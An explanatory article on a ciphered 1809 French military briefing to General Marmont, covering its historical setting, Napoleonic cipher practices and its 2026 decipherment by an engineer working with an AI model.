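# The coded 1809 briefing to General Marmont: its text, its cipher and its place in Napoleon's war with Austria

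## The letter, the people and the situation in March 1809

The briefing to General Marmont is a French military letter of late March 1809, written almost entirely in cipher. The headquarters of Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson and viceroy of Italy, sent it to Auguste de Marmont, who commanded a small French army in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. It describes the position of the French and allied armies in the last weeks before Austria went to war with France. The cipher key was lost, and no later reader could make sense of the letter until September 2026, when Carter Church, an engineer at the American security company SentinelOne, published a reading he had made with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

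The sheet begins with one line of ordinary French, in which the writer tells "Monsieur le Général Marmont" that he must have received letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the current month. According to *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026), 24 rows of two-digit numbers, stray letters and invented marks follow. They contain 1,300 cipher units (written occurrences of a sign) and 155 distinct signs. The only known source for the letter is a photograph that the French officer Lieutenant-Colonel J. Vilcoq published in 1969 with an article on Napoleonic ciphers in the *Revue historique des Armées*. *Les articles consacrés au chiffre dans la revue historique des armées* (Cavarroc) lists the article at pages 22 to 27 of that year's fourth issue. The online scan of the photograph has about nineteen pixels for each sign.

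Plaintext is the readable message, before enciphering or after deciphering. A cipher replaces its letters or words with other signs, and a key is the table that shows which sign stands for which letter or word. Michelle Waldispühl, who studies old ciphers at the University of Oslo, stresses that only the people meant to read the message share the key, which one uses to encrypt it and the other to decrypt it. The French historian Daniel Tant compiled a partial key for this cipher. ARCSI, an association of French cipher specialists, hosts it as *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont* (the heading has Grammont, not Marmont). In this key, the letter A is 22, and C is either 47 or a small triangle.

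Napoleon ordered the letter but did not write it, which is one of two points that much of the press coverage got wrong. Lenta.ru's *Послание Наполеона расшифровали спустя 217 лет* (2026), a Russian report, introduces a quotation from it with the words "Napoleon wrote", and *Hat óra alatt fejtette meg azt, amit 217 évig senki* (Grica, 2026), a piece for the Hungarian site Index, has a headline about Napoleon's secret message. The letter's opening sentence, as quoted in Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026), shows that someone else wrote it, because it refers to orders that "sa Majesté m'a chargé de vous donner" ("His Majesty has charged me to give you"). The mistake is understandable, since Eugène's letters to Marmont often consisted largely of instructions from Napoleon, his stepfather. In August 1806 he told Marmont that he was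 copying them word for word.

The other error concerns Marmont's rank. Grica, Linternaute and Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* call him a marshal, and Satoshi Tomokiyo's Cryptiana, a long-running online catalogue of unsolved ciphers, lists the letter under "Marshal Marmont". In March 1809 he was still a general, and the first line of the letter addresses him as one. Napoleon promoted him that summer, after the battle of Wagram, and Lenta.ru gets this right.

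### Napoleon, Eugène and Marmont

Napoleon Bonaparte, Emperor of the French since 1804 and King of Italy since 1805, spent the end of 1808 campaigning in Spain. He left his generals to finish the conquest, set out from Valladolid on 17 January 1809 and reached Paris during the night of the 22nd. The nineteenth-century historian Adolphe Thiers, in *Histoire du Consulat et de l'Empire*, says he hurried back mainly because Vienna, Munich, Dresden and Milan were sending reports of Austrian rearmament and because people at court in Paris had begun to intrigue. Napoleon stayed in Paris until the war began and ran his preparations by letter.

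Eugène de Beauharnais was the Empress Joséphine's son by her first marriage. He was twenty-seven, had governed northern Italy from Milan since 1805, and had not yet commanded an army in the field. If Austria attacked, he would have to lead the Army of Italy, the force nearest to Marmont's. Most of Napoleon's orders to Dalmatia also passed through him.

Marmont was thirty-four, an artilleryman by training and a personal friend of Napoleon, whom he had followed for some fifteen years. He took over in Dalmatia in the summer of 1806, and he gives a proud and detailed account of his time there in *Mémoires du maréchal Marmont, duc de Raguse*. He found the bread foul and more than a quarter of the army in hospital, replaced the single large hospital at Zara with small ones a day's journey from each unit, and put his men to building roads. He writes there that the next summer's heat never put more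 than five hundred men in hospital at once, but in a letter to the war minister in March 1808 he gave the highest number of sick as seven hundred. The gap is small, but it is a reason for some care with the other figures he recalled years later.

In early 1808 Napoleon made Marmont duke of Ragusa, after the old city republic now called Dubrovnik. Within weeks he was berating him for taking nearly 400,000 francs from the army's pay chest to spend on other things. Marmont replied that he had had soldiers to feed and forts to build, on orders that came without money. He was also unhappy in the post, and complained that he had been left to a painful inactivity in an obscure corner while almost all of the army had been fighting under the emperor's eyes.

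Marmont's relations with the viceroy, Eugène, had soured by the start of 1809. The Franciscan friars, who served half the parishes of Dalmatia, had asked Marmont to be the patron of one of their two provinces, and he had agreed because he thought they could keep the population loyal in a war with Austria. Eugène took offence, and the official newspaper in Milan rebuked Marmont. On 3 January Marmont appealed directly to Napoleon, adding that he would say nothing more to Eugène about it so as not to make things worse. Eugène's letters to him in March are brisk and practical and show no trace of the quarrel.

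### Why Austria chose war

On 8 February 1809 the Austrian government decided to go to war because of events in Spain. In the spring of 1808 Napoleon had deposed the Spanish Bourbons and given their kingdom to his brother Joseph. Ministers in Vienna concluded, in Church's summary, that the Habsburgs would be next unless they struck while Napoleon's best troops were busy in Spain. The war party at court could also point to the surrender of an entire French corps at Bailén, in southern Spain, in July 1808 as evidence that a French army could be badly beaten.

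Austria also had a better army than the one Napoleon had beaten in 1805. Archduke Charles, the emperor's younger brother and the Habsburgs' best general, had spent three years rebuilding it. Church puts it at 340,000 regulars, plus 240,000 men in the Landwehr, a new militia. The militia figure is a paper strength, so the two figures don't add up to a field army of 580,000.

Thiers adds two motives that have less to do with Spain. The Austrians had missed a chance in 1806 and 1807, when Napoleon was fighting in Poland, and did not want to miss another. They had also armed so heavily that they had to either fight or disarm. Meanwhile, Austrian diplomats came to terms with Britain and tried to draw Russia away from its alliance with France. Tsar Alexander would not break with Napoleon, but the Austrians hoped a first victory might bring him over.

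Eugène's letters, which Marmont printed in his memoirs, show how quickly the French view changed. On 27 January Eugène forwarded instructions that Napoleon had written in Valladolid on the 14th. In them Napoleon told Marmont what to do if the Austrians opened hostilities, but added that this was hard to believe. On 8 March Eugène reported eleven new Austrian regiments at Laibach (now Ljubljana), Klagenfurt and Villach, with large depots on the river Isonzo, and he expected an attack on Italy and the Tyrol. He wrote "Tout est à la guerre" (everything points to war). On 14 March he told Marmont that Napoleon had finished his preparations in Germany and that by the 20th the armies would be facing each other at every point, although the emperor did not mean to attack first. He also assured Marmont that Russia was wholeheartedly on the French side, though Thiers thought the tsar's conduct much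 more ambiguous.

### Marmont's isolation

Dalmatia is a long, narrow strip of coast and islands, mostly in present-day Croatia, facing Italy across the Adriatic. The most important places for Marmont were Zara (now Zadar), his main base in the north, Ragusa further down the coast, and Cattaro (now Kotor, in Montenegro) at the southern end. Ottoman Bosnia lay inland to the east. Marmont was on good terms with its pasha, but he could expect no French troops from that direction.

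The river Zermagna (now Zrmanja) formed Dalmatia's northern border with Austrian Croatia. According to Marmont, an army could leave Dalmatia only by the main road, which crossed the upper part of the river. The land route to Eugène followed that road through Croatia, continued past the port of Fiume (now Rijeka) and through the country around Laibach, and crossed the Isonzo into the Kingdom of Italy. Austria held nearly all of this route. The French armies in Germany were even further away, behind more Austrian territory. One French garrison, on the island of Corfu, could be reached without crossing Austrian territory, but it was far to the south and in no position to help; a year earlier Napoleon had been pressing Marmont to send gunpowder there.

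Church gives Marmont's strength as about 13,000 men, by Napoleon's count. The January instructions assumed 17,000, with more than 16,000 of them free to take position on the frontier. In his memoirs, Marmont put the field army he assembled in March at 9,500 infantry, 400 horses and twelve guns. At least part of the difference arises because his figure leaves out the garrisons of the coastal fortresses, where he had left a whole regiment, several smaller units and everyone unfit to march. He reckoned that he faced eighteen Croatian battalions of 1,200 men each, or 21,600 infantry, with 24 guns, but admitted that these troops were much inferior to his own. Marmont was describing his own victories and had good reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers, but even a much smaller force on that road would have been enough to stop a courier.

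In January Napoleon had told Marmont to take position on the frontier, so that the Austrians would have to keep an equal force opposite him, and to manoeuvre towards a junction with the Army of Italy. Only if things went badly was he to fall back on the entrenched camp at Zara, where Napoleon thought he could hold out for a year. On 8 March Eugène raised the demand. The army of Dalmatia was now to hold down an Austrian force a third larger than itself, and Marmont would be worth nothing to the army in Italy if he stayed inactive at Zara.

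These orders made Marmont's timing depend on news of events several hundred kilometres away. He later explained that he could not safely push into Croatia until the Army of Italy had some success. If he reached the middle of the country and then learned that the Army of Italy had been defeated, he would find it hard to stay and humiliating to turn back.

News was slow even in peacetime. In 1808 a letter from the war minister in Paris took three weeks to reach Marmont at Zara, and one from Napoleon at Bayonne, in south-west France, took nearly as long. An aide-de-camp travelling in the other direction that January took eleven days at most. News from Milan could also be late. On 27 January 1809 Eugène wrote to Marmont that the emperor would soon go to Paris, but Napoleon had already been there for four days.

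More than two years earlier, in September 1806, when a wider war seemed possible, Eugène had warned Marmont that land communications might fail completely. They would then have to write by sea, through Venice, Volano, Ravenna and Rimini. He left out Ancona, which is only about 150 kilometres from Zara across the water, because he thought an enemy might blockade it. He sent Marmont a cipher with the letter and suggested that they practise with it now and then to be sure they would understand each other. The sea route was also dangerous. In January 1808, when Napoleon wanted small boats to carry powder down the coast to Corfu past enemy cruisers, he reckoned that three or four out of five would arrive. Powder was a slower cargo and the route was different, so these odds do not apply exactly to a courier bound for Zara, but they give an idea of the losses Napoleon was prepared to accept.

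Losing the letter Napoleon had in mind could have hurt the French much more than losing a powder boat, because it would set out where each force stood, and in mid-March the Austrians still had time to adjust their plans. They knew that the French were arming, and Thiers believed that Napoleon meant his first troop movements towards Bavaria and Friuli as a warning to them. But they could not easily get from spies and travellers a single, recent list from a French headquarters, with commanders and numbers, that would show a staff officer where the line was thin. The text was in cipher, so a captor without the key could read only the one line in clear, which showed that Eugène's headquarters was writing to Marmont and had done so three times that month.

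The January instructions already allowed for intercepted couriers. Marmont was to treat these instructions as standing orders whenever no others got through. He could not learn from them where the other armies were, and on 16 March Napoleon, in Paris, ordered Eugène to send him that information in cipher.

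## French army ciphers under Napoleon and the one used for this letter

French headquarters under Napoleon used two classes of cipher. A small cipher (*petit chiffre*) had a key of about 150 entries, usually shared by only two commanders. A great cipher (*grand chiffre*) had a thousand entries or more and served the highest command. In Spain, according to the Instituto de Ingeniería de España (2009), the French sent urgent messages in small ciphers and strategic ones in the great cipher. The letter to Marmont surveyed every French and allied army, so by that division it belonged in a great cipher, but Eugène's headquarters used a small one.

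### How the keys worked and who held them

The keys to small and great ciphers both contain several kinds of entry. *Segmenting Numerical Substitution Ciphers* (2022), a study of old number ciphers, lists signs for letters, common syllables and prepositions, and whole words (often names), as well as nulls, which stand for nothing and only confuse a codebreaker. A small cipher consists mainly of letters and syllables, with a limited number of words. A great cipher adds numbers for hundreds of the words and names that come up in military letters, so the clerk has much less to spell out.

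ARCSI's *Petit chiffre de 1813* reproduces part of a small cipher from the last years of the Empire. The letter R is 169, "la" is 106, "le" is 117 and the word "direction" is 75. The Duchy of Warsaw is 64, and numbers above 200 stand for places such as Pultusk (270) and Zakroczyn (263), which mattered mostly to the troops stationed near them. Some numbers have two meanings. For example, 67 is both the syllable "di" and the word "division", and the reader had to work out from context which was meant. The French called this key "small" even though its numbers run to at least 280, which makes it nearly twice the usual size.

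Compiling a new code of a thousand entries for every general would have been slow, but French offices were already using partly printed forms before the Revolution. Cryptiana's *An original French naval code 1778* (2025) describes a form printed with syllables and words in alphabetical order and an empty section headed "NOMS de Lieux" (place names), which a clerk filled in for the code's intended users. That code had 850 numbers, compared with 1,200 in the diplomatic codes of Napoleon's time, according to Cryptiana.

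The great cipher of the war in Spain grew in a similar way. The collector Hansky (2021), in *A dispatch from the French Minister of War Clarke to General Caffarelli*, traces it to a seventeenth-century diplomatic code of about 1,200 entries, which the French enlarged to 1,400 by adding the places, rivers, armies and commanders of the Spanish war. Frank McLynn puts the addition at 250 numbers in *Maligned master of Boney's cipher*, his Irish Times review of Mark Urban's book on the cipher. Graham-Smith (2017), in *Secret Devices used to defeat Napoleon Bonaparte*, explains that each user needed two tables, one for enciphering and one for deciphering. The sender looked up words in an alphabetical list, while the receiver looked up numbers. ARCSI's *Code inconnu*, an undated French table with Spanish place names in it, is a deciphering table. It begins with "re" at 1 and "grand" at 2, and has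 General Clausel at 45, Ciudad Rodrigo at 107 and Badajoz at 108.

Only Napoleon and the generals commanding his armies used the great cipher. Hansky recounts that when Napoleon left for Russia in 1812, the tables went to Henri Clarke, the minister of war, who kept up the correspondence with Spain. Small ciphers were more private. Eugène enclosed one in a letter to Marmont in 1806, and it may or may not be the one his staff used in 1809. Later, in Spain, Marmont had a small cipher with an officer named Jardet, and Cryptiana's *Transcoding of Message in Code by Napoleon's General (1812)* (2021) mentions a reconstruction of its key. A small cipher was much easier to break than a great one, but if the enemy captured a key that only two men held, it exposed only the letters between them.

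### Clarke's dispatch of October 1812

A good example of the great cipher is a dispatch that Clarke sent from Paris on 19 October 1812 to General Caffarelli, commander of the Army of the North in Spain. Wellington was then besieging Burgos, and two other French armies had just set out against the British from the south. Hansky bought the letter in 2021 from an American dealer, who had acquired it at an estate auction.

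Nearly all of it is in plain French. The clerk enciphered only three passages, 27 numbers in all. In the first, Marshal Soult has asked King Joseph for a few days' rest. The second gives the dates on which the two armies should have set out, "from the 10th to the 12th at the latest", and the third gives their route, to the river Tagus by way of the town of Tarancón:

| Number | 1383 | 906 | 670 | 701 | 323 | 761 | 289 | 168 | 718 | 694 |
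|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | le Tage | en | se | direct | ant | par | ta | ra | n | con |

A single number stands for the Tagus, including the article, but the clerk had to build Tarancón from four pieces. He also wrote "directant", which is not a French word, for "dirigeant" ("heading"), and Hansky suggests that he couldn't find the right syllables in the table. In the second passage he used 58 for "aux" and, two numbers later, 703 for the same word, so the great cipher too had more than one number for some entries.

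None of the 27 numbers occurs twice, so a captor who had only this letter could not have used number frequencies to break the cipher. A table of 1,400 entries would have been quite safe from him if he had seen only the numbers, but the French text around them gave clues to their meaning. Seven numbers follow the statement that the armies would have been able to set out on the march, and ten more stand for what they were then to move on. Anyone could tell that the first group held a date and the second a place. Leaving most of a letter unenciphered was common at the time, and Hansky presumes that this was to save the clerk's time.

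Someone on Caffarelli's side weakened the cipher's security further by writing the plaintext of the three passages on a strip of paper and gluing it to the letter. The margin repeats the passages in a second code, table 29, perhaps because Caffarelli meant to pass the news on to his divisional commanders. Hansky calls the sheet a kind of Rosetta Stone, which compromised both tables for every number it contained. Cryptiana notes that the two coded versions differ in length, so their numbers do not correspond one for one. The reading does not depend on the strip, because Cipherbrain's *A coded dispatch from 1812 and its exciting story* reports that the historian Jean-François Bouchaudy found the original table, number 24, in the French military archives at Vincennes.

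### How Scovell read French letters

George Scovell, a staff officer who had been an engraver's apprentice, read much of the great cipher for Wellington before anyone captured a copy of the key. He had started with an easier code of 150 numbers that the French were using in Portugal, and according to Graham-Smith he broke it in two days. The great cipher took him most of 1812 and required many intercepted letters, which Spanish guerrillas supplied by ambushing couriers.

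The French generals helped Scovell by writing so much of their letters in clear. In July 1812 King Joseph wrote to Marmont, by then a marshal commanding the Army of Portugal, that he had given orders to a general concerning "la vallée du 1383". Given where the armies stood, the river was almost certainly the Tagus, and Clarke's clerk was still using the same number for it three months later. Such guesses were sometimes wrong. Wellington took 498, a town in the same letter, to be Plasencia, but it meant Aranjuez. Scovell could test old guesses against each new letter, however, and by the end of the year he had worked out about 900 numbers.

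In The Irish Times, McLynn describes two other weaknesses. The purely military words were bunched between code numbers 1200 and 1450, apparently because the French had added them in one block instead of scattering them through the table. Captured couriers, relieved to be held by the British and not the guerrillas, also talked freely about affairs at Joseph's court, which gave Scovell more context for his guesses. The French also sent several copies of important letters by different routes, which made it more likely that one would arrive but also that another would be captured.

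The French might have limited the harm by changing the key, but Hansky says they did so only after the battle of Vitoria in June 1813, where Wellington's troops captured Joseph's own tables. The delay had already hurt Marmont by then, though it is hard to say how much. Wellington beat him at Salamanca on 22 July 1812, and Graham-Smith gives Scovell's work a large part of the credit. But six days before the battle, Wellington wrote that he still could not entirely decipher Joseph's latest letter to Marmont.

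### Lehning's case for a decline

In *Le déclin de l'art de chiffrer sous Napoléon*, Hervé Lehning (2020) blames the loss of expertise during the Revolution as well as carelessness. He argues that French cryptography had reached a first peak in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries under the Rossignols, a family of royal cipher experts. One of the great public grievances of 1789 was the *cabinet noir*, the office that secretly opened and read people's letters. When the revolutionaries abolished it, skills passed down through generations seem to have been lost too. Enciphering only the secret parts of a message then became almost systematic, first in the revolutionary army and later in Napoleon's. The army had both small and great ciphers, but Lehning says it would be no exaggeration to call them all small because of the way they were used.

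Lehning's main example is an order from Marshal Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, dated 17 September 1813, a month before the battle of Leipzig. Berthier's staff sent it in several copies and enciphered each one separately from the plaintext. In one copy, nearly everything after the opening words is in numbers. In another, whole sentences are unenciphered. That copy begins in plain French, telling a marshal that the emperor orders him to march as soon as possible, and then continues 167 138 169 106 171 15 117. After "march" one expects "sur" ("to") and a place, so Lehning takes 167, 138 and 169 as S, U and R. The destination was the river Saale. With these letters and a few others, an enemy could begin to read the more heavily enciphered copy.

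ARCSI's list of the 1813 small cipher supports him. It gives 169 for R, 106 for "la" and 117 for "le", which fits "sur la Saale" exactly, so the list is very probably part of the key Berthier's staff were using. It also shows a second leak between the two copies. One clerk wrote "direction" as the single number 75, while the other spelled it out, starting with 67 for "di" and 126 for "re". An enemy holding both copies could compare the two versions and learn what 75 meant.

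Other writers agree that French cryptography declined. McLynn says France had to start almost from scratch because the aristocrats who knew how to devise codes had died in the Terror. Arboit, in *L'émergence d'une cryptographie militaire en France*, still sees the effects of the decline in August 1870, when Marshal Bazaine complained that he had no means of enciphering and the army staff could offer him only an old diplomatic code with no military vocabulary.

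Lehning shows convincingly that the French used their ciphers badly. Clarke's dispatch supports him, since the clerk who enciphered it worked in a Paris ministry and did not have the excuse of being in a field camp. The claim that the French had lost their expertise is more of an inference. Poor habits among staff officers do not prove that nobody in France still knew how to build a good key, and the great cipher, inherited from the old monarchy, stood up well when clerks used it fully. Some letters were also enciphered whole rather than in part. Several in Scovell's collection are entirely in numbers, and the briefing to Marmont is too, apart from one line and one word.

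### What the briefing's cipher consists of

Of the briefing's 155 signs, Church counts 29 that stand for whole words and two that stand for a doubled S. If the remaining 124 all stand for single letters, each letter of the alphabet has about five signs on average. There are only a hundred two-digit numbers, even counting 00 to 09, so at least 55 of the 155 signs must be something else. This is presumably why the maker of the key also used letters and invented marks.

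In a homophonic cipher, the clerk can write a letter with any of several signs each time it occurs, and common letters have more signs than rare ones. The 29 word-signs let him write the words he needed most often, including "de", "que", "les", "vous" and "général", with a single stroke or number. This saved him labour and kept the most common short words of French from being spelled out letter by letter.

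Whoever designed the cipher also put some thought into the signs for a doubled S. SS is common in French, and double letters stand out in a simple cipher because the same sign appears twice in a row. Writing SS as one sign avoids that repetition.

In row 14, the clerk wrote the word CONSEQUENT ("consequent") in ordinary letters. He may have forgotten to encipher it, or he may have thought it harmless, since it reveals nothing about troops. With a larger code, he could have written it as a single number, such as the 123 assigned to it in the undated *Code inconnu*. The unenciphered word might have confused a hasty reader, because this cipher also uses ordinary letters as signs. Applying the key to the word would have turned its N, E and Q into D, L and T.

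### Tant's table

Before September 2026, Tant's table was the only published part of the key. Its heading has "Général Grammont" instead of Marmont and gives the year as 1809, but the table cites no source for the name or the year. The key still belongs to the letter to Marmont, because its values account for 435 of the letter's 1,300 cipher units. The year agrees with Church's dating of the letter.

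ARCSI prints these values:

| Letter | Signs | Letter | Signs | Letter | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | J | 26, ∃ | S | 76, g |
| B | ! | K | 33 | SS | 48, l |
| C | 47, ∆ | L | 59, e | T | 65, q |
| D | 81, n | M | 12, i | U | 82 |
| E | 35 | N | 31, x | V | 15 |
| F | 68, m | O | 42, y | W | none |
| G | 27, a | P | 55, l | X | none |
| H | 73 | Q | 64 | Y | 17 |
| I | 96, b | R | 79 | Z | 83, & |

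Church says that Tant documented 33 letter values, and he counts the doubled S separately, but the list has 38 without it. Ten letters have one sign each and fourteen have two. The two signs for SS bring the total to 40, of which 24 are numbers and 16 are letters or marks. Nothing in the list explains why Church's count is five lower.

The letter l appears twice in the list, beside both P and SS, so 55 22 l 35 could be either *passe* ("passes") or *pape* ("pope"). A French officer would seldom have had trouble choosing between the two, but a careful key maker would have avoided the ambiguity. Either the list has a mistake here or it has merged two marks that look alike on the original sheet.

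The distribution of signs also shows how incomplete the table is. E, by far the most common letter in French, has only one sign, as do A, R and U, while the much rarer F, J and Z have two each. Homophonic ciphers are designed to give common letters more signs, so the real key must have had many more for E and other common letters. Their absence from the table helps explain why Tant's values cover only a third of the letter to Marmont.

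A list of words appears below the letters, with an empty space beside each word. It includes short words such as "dans", "pour" and "leur", as well as "général", "Maréchal", "sa Majesté" and "virgule" ("comma"). The list has 29 entries, counting "sa Majesté" as one. Church found the same number of word-signs in the letter, and all five of the words he gives as examples are on the list. This suggests that the two sets are identical but does not prove it, because a common word could have had two signs and a rare one might never have come up. Tant therefore knew or suspected which words had their own signs, but published none of those signs.

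### One word in two spellings

Even this partial table is enough to show the cipher at work. The French word *midi* ("noon" or "south") has four letters, each with two signs in the table. A clerk could write it like this on one line and quite differently on the next:

| | M | I | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spelling | 12 | 96 | 81 | b |
| Second spelling | i | b | n | 96 |

The sender has two choices for each of the four letters, so he can spell the word in sixteen ways. The receiver finds M whether he looks up 12 or i, so he reads the same word from any of the spellings. Someone without the key sees nothing obvious in common between the two groups, and cannot tell from either one that the second and fourth letters are the same.

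Longer words can be written in more ways. *Mission* can take six signs for its seven letters, 12 96 48 b 42 31, with 48 standing for the double S. A clerk could also encipher the two S's separately, and would then have 192 ways of writing the word.

This variety defeats the oldest method of codebreaking, counting how often each sign appears. In ordinary French roughly one letter in seven is an E. If each letter had a single sign, the sign for E would appear about 190 times in a text of 1,300 letters, far more often than any other. A codebreaker could identify it at a glance and go on to the next most frequent letters. But if E had nine signs, as McLynn says it had in the French code introduced after 1810, and the clerk used them evenly, each would appear only about 21 times, roughly as often as a V with one sign. A list of signs in order of frequency would then no longer resemble the order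 of letters in French.

### What still gives such a cipher away

Spreading a letter's count over several signs leaves other patterns of the language in place. In French, Q is nearly always followed by U. Tant's table has one sign for each of these letters, so *quatre* ("four") and *quand* ("when") must both begin 64 82. More signs for U would blur the pattern without removing it, since only a few signs could follow Q. The word-sign for "que" helped hide the pattern by removing the most common place where the two letters meet.

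Repeated words are another weakness, and a survey of armies is bound to contain them. If a clerk wrote *midi* as 12 96 81 b and later as 12 b 81 96, the signs for M and D would stay the same and the two signs for I would swap places. Anyone who noticed the two groups could suspect that 96 and b stood for the same letter before knowing which letter it was. Clerks' habits make such near-repeats more likely. Choosing evenly among five or more signs for every letter, hundreds of times, takes effort, and a tired clerk drifts towards the signs he remembers.

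The word-signs have drawbacks too. "De" is so common in French that a single sign for it may occur more often than most letter signs, which brings back some of the uneven frequencies that the other signs removed. A word-sign also appears in different surroundings from a letter sign, because it can have complete words on both sides.

Length matters most, because a guess about a sign can be checked wherever that sign occurs. With 1,300 units and 155 signs, each sign occurs about eight times on average, and a wrong guess will rarely make sense in all of those places. In Clarke's 27 numbers, every sign occurs only once, so no guess could be checked against a second place. Computers can test enormous numbers of guesses, and they have solved several kinds of homophonic cipher, including those used in an eighteenth-century manuscript of a German secret society and a long message by the Zodiac killer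 in California.

### How strong the cipher was

The briefing's key was almost the same size as the code of about 150 entries that Marmont was using in 1811. Tomokiyo mentions that code on the Cryptiana site, and Church cites it as a sign that the briefing's key was not large either. Marmont took over the Army of Portugal in 1811, so his code may well be the one that Scovell broke in two days. However, Scovell had a regular supply of letters containing plenty of unenciphered French, whereas anyone who captured the briefing would have had a single sheet whose only full line of French mentions no armies.

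By writing the greeting in clear, Eugène's clerk also kept a useful clue out of the cipher. In 1813 General Cassan, trapped by the allies in Pamplona, wrote to Soult in a homophonic cipher of just over 60 signs, with six for E and four each for A and I. He enciphered his greeting and left gaps between the words. A decipherer guessed that the letter began "Monsieur le Maréchal", confirmed it from some short words further down, and had the whole text within hours.

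The briefing's cipher was much stronger than Cassan's and about as strong as the ordinary 150-entry codes, with the advantage that the clerk enciphered almost the entire letter. It was much weaker than the great cipher because it had far fewer words and no large stock of place names. The clerk had to spell out towns, rivers and most commanders' names letter by letter, which gave a codebreaker more material. The small cipher of 1813, with its syllables and at least 280 numbers, was probably also harder to break, at least until Berthier's staff sent out two versions of the same order.

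Nobody deciphered the letter for 217 years, but that is weak evidence that the cipher was strong, because hardly anyone could have seen the text for most of that time, and from 1969 only Vilcoq's photograph was available. In March 1809 the cipher had to stay unbroken only until the armies had moved and the information was stale. It was probably adequate for that, provided the Austrians had no codebreaker as skilled as Scovell and did not capture a second letter in the same key.

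## How the letter was read in 2026 and how sure the reading is

Codebreakers could first work on the letter in 1969, when Vilcoq printed his photograph of it on a plate after page 24 of "Le chiffre sous le Premier Empire". Few of them are likely to have noticed, because the *Revue historique des Armées* seldom published articles on ciphers. Cavarroc lists only six between 1946 and 1986. The plate also gave the wrong date for the letter, and for years people thought it was from 1807.

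Persée, a French online archive of academic journals, later put the article on the web, including the plate. Anyone could then see the 24 rows of cipher as an image, but nobody had typed them out, so a text search would not find them.

Tant's table reached the internet separately, as part of a large collection of historical codes for which he gathers material from archives all over France. He probably had a source other than the 1969 plate, because he dated the key to 1809, while the plate pointed to 1807. His heading named a General Grammont, so a search for Marmont could easily have missed the table. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), nobody had connected the table with the letter before.

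Satoshi Tomokiyo made the letter a recognised puzzle by putting it on the website Cryptiana's list of unsolved ciphers. In Cipherbrain's *Norbert Biermann solves encrypted letters from the 17th century*, the cipher writer Klaus Schmeh calls the site a treasure trove and says Tomokiyo was one of the main proofreaders of Schmeh's codebreaking handbook. Tomokiyo updates the list when other people solve something on it. In February 2026, for example, Cryptiana (2026) credited Sergey Ryabov with reconstructing the key to a French ambassador's letter of 1574 from a second letter that had a decipherment in its margin.

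Tomokiyo's entry for the Marmont letter was titled "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)". He described the system and quoted the line in clear, but did not reproduce the ciphertext. In the late summer of 2026, Daniel Bourdeau read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from such lists within a few weeks, apparently with the help of AI models. He stopped on this one because he could not find the ciphertext anywhere, and his notes on it, as Church quotes them, end with "There is nothing to work on".

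In the documented attempts to read the letter, Tant recovered part of the key, perhaps from other papers, and Bourdeau never saw the cipher. These attempts are much more limited than the effort described in Ammon News' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026), which reports that several researchers tried over the decades to reconstruct the contents.

### Church's publication and the press

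Church had never broken a cipher. In September 2026 he came across a post by Carter Leffen, who was not a cryptographer either, about a 1941 German army Enigma message that had been listed as unsolved for decades. Leffen had deciphered it with GPT-6 Astra, which worked on the problem for about ten hours. The post led Church to Cryptiana and then to Bourdeau's notes, and he decided to try to decipher the letter to Marmont.

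He published his reading on his own website on 18 September, about a week after seeing Leffen's post. He released his transcription, the table of sign values and the scripts at the same time.

Newspapers first reported the result on 1 October, the day after Church announced it on X. *Il déchiffre une lettre de 217 ans adressée à un général* (Imperatrice, 2026) presented both the six hours and a specialist's confirmation as Church's own statements. By 6 October, Linternaute was reporting without attribution that the result had passed a check. The French news agency AFP published a longer piece on AI and historical documents on 16 October.

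### Six hours with the plate

According to Church, the model worked for about six hours. No transcription existed, so it had to make one first. It cut the image of the plate into rows and read them line by line, giving a provisional name to every mark that looked different. It gave separate names to marks that might have been the same sign in slightly different handwriting. This produced 1,320 units and 175 provisional signs. After comparing the shapes, it settled on 1,300 units and 155 signs.

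Starting with too many signs was safer than starting with too few. In a homophonic cipher, several signs can stand for the same letter, so if the model had counted two ways of writing one sign as two signs, both would have come out as the same letter. Merging two different signs does more harm, because the merged sign then has two values and garbles words throughout the text.

The model then held fixed Tant's 33 letter values and the word CONSEQUENT, which the clerk had left uncoded, because these were already known. The table left 865 units to work out from the letter itself.

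For these the model wrote a search program that used a standard technique called simulated annealing. The program repeatedly changes a trial key and checks whether each change makes the text look more like French. It measures this only by how common the text's short runs of letters are in a sample of real French, drawn here from Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont's own memoirs.

Some signs disrupted otherwise good French no matter which letter the model tried for them. The model tested these signs as whole words and so found the 29 word-signs. Antipov (2026), in *Историки ждали больше двух веков*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, adds that some signs were nulls. If so, fewer than 124 signs stand for single letters.

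The model kept going back to the image throughout. If a proposed value for a sign made one passage read better, the model checked every other place where the sign occurs and kept the value only if the French improved in all of them.

### What people supplied

As Antipov points out, the model relied on other people's work. Vilcoq had published the letter and Persée had scanned it. Tomokiyo had singled it out as unsolved, and Bourdeau's notes showed that the ciphertext was missing. Church chose the target, supplied the image and set the goal.

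It is less clear whether Church or the model brought in Tant's table. Live Science reports that Church gave the model one prompt and one image. Linternaute says the model found the table during its own research, and The News International also credits the model with making the link. Church himself says only that the work began with two files, the plate and the table. If the press reports are right, the model made a useful discovery, since the name in the heading is wrong. But Tant had already compiled the values, which covered a third of the text.

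"One prompt" may also understate Church's part. According to Antipov, Church had the model write the search program and later repeated the search with different texts as a check. The repeat, at least, seems to have been a separate request.

In a post on X, which Linternaute translates, Church wrote that the cipher was not hard and that cryptographers could easily have broken it if they had put in the time and energy. The obstacle was the labour of transcribing, cataloguing, translating and then breaking it, which takes several skills. In the AFP report, Blick's *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026), he says that the job could have taken weeks without digital tools and that AI mainly brings perseverance.

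He is probably right about the cipher. It was much stronger than Cassan's cipher at Pamplona, but a solver with Tant's table would have had a third of the text before starting. The six hours are not quite comparable with his weeks, though, because they cover only the model's running time, not Church's own work, while the weeks are for someone without a computer. A specialist with ordinary codebreaking software would have taken somewhere between the two, and would have spent much of that time typing out the plate.

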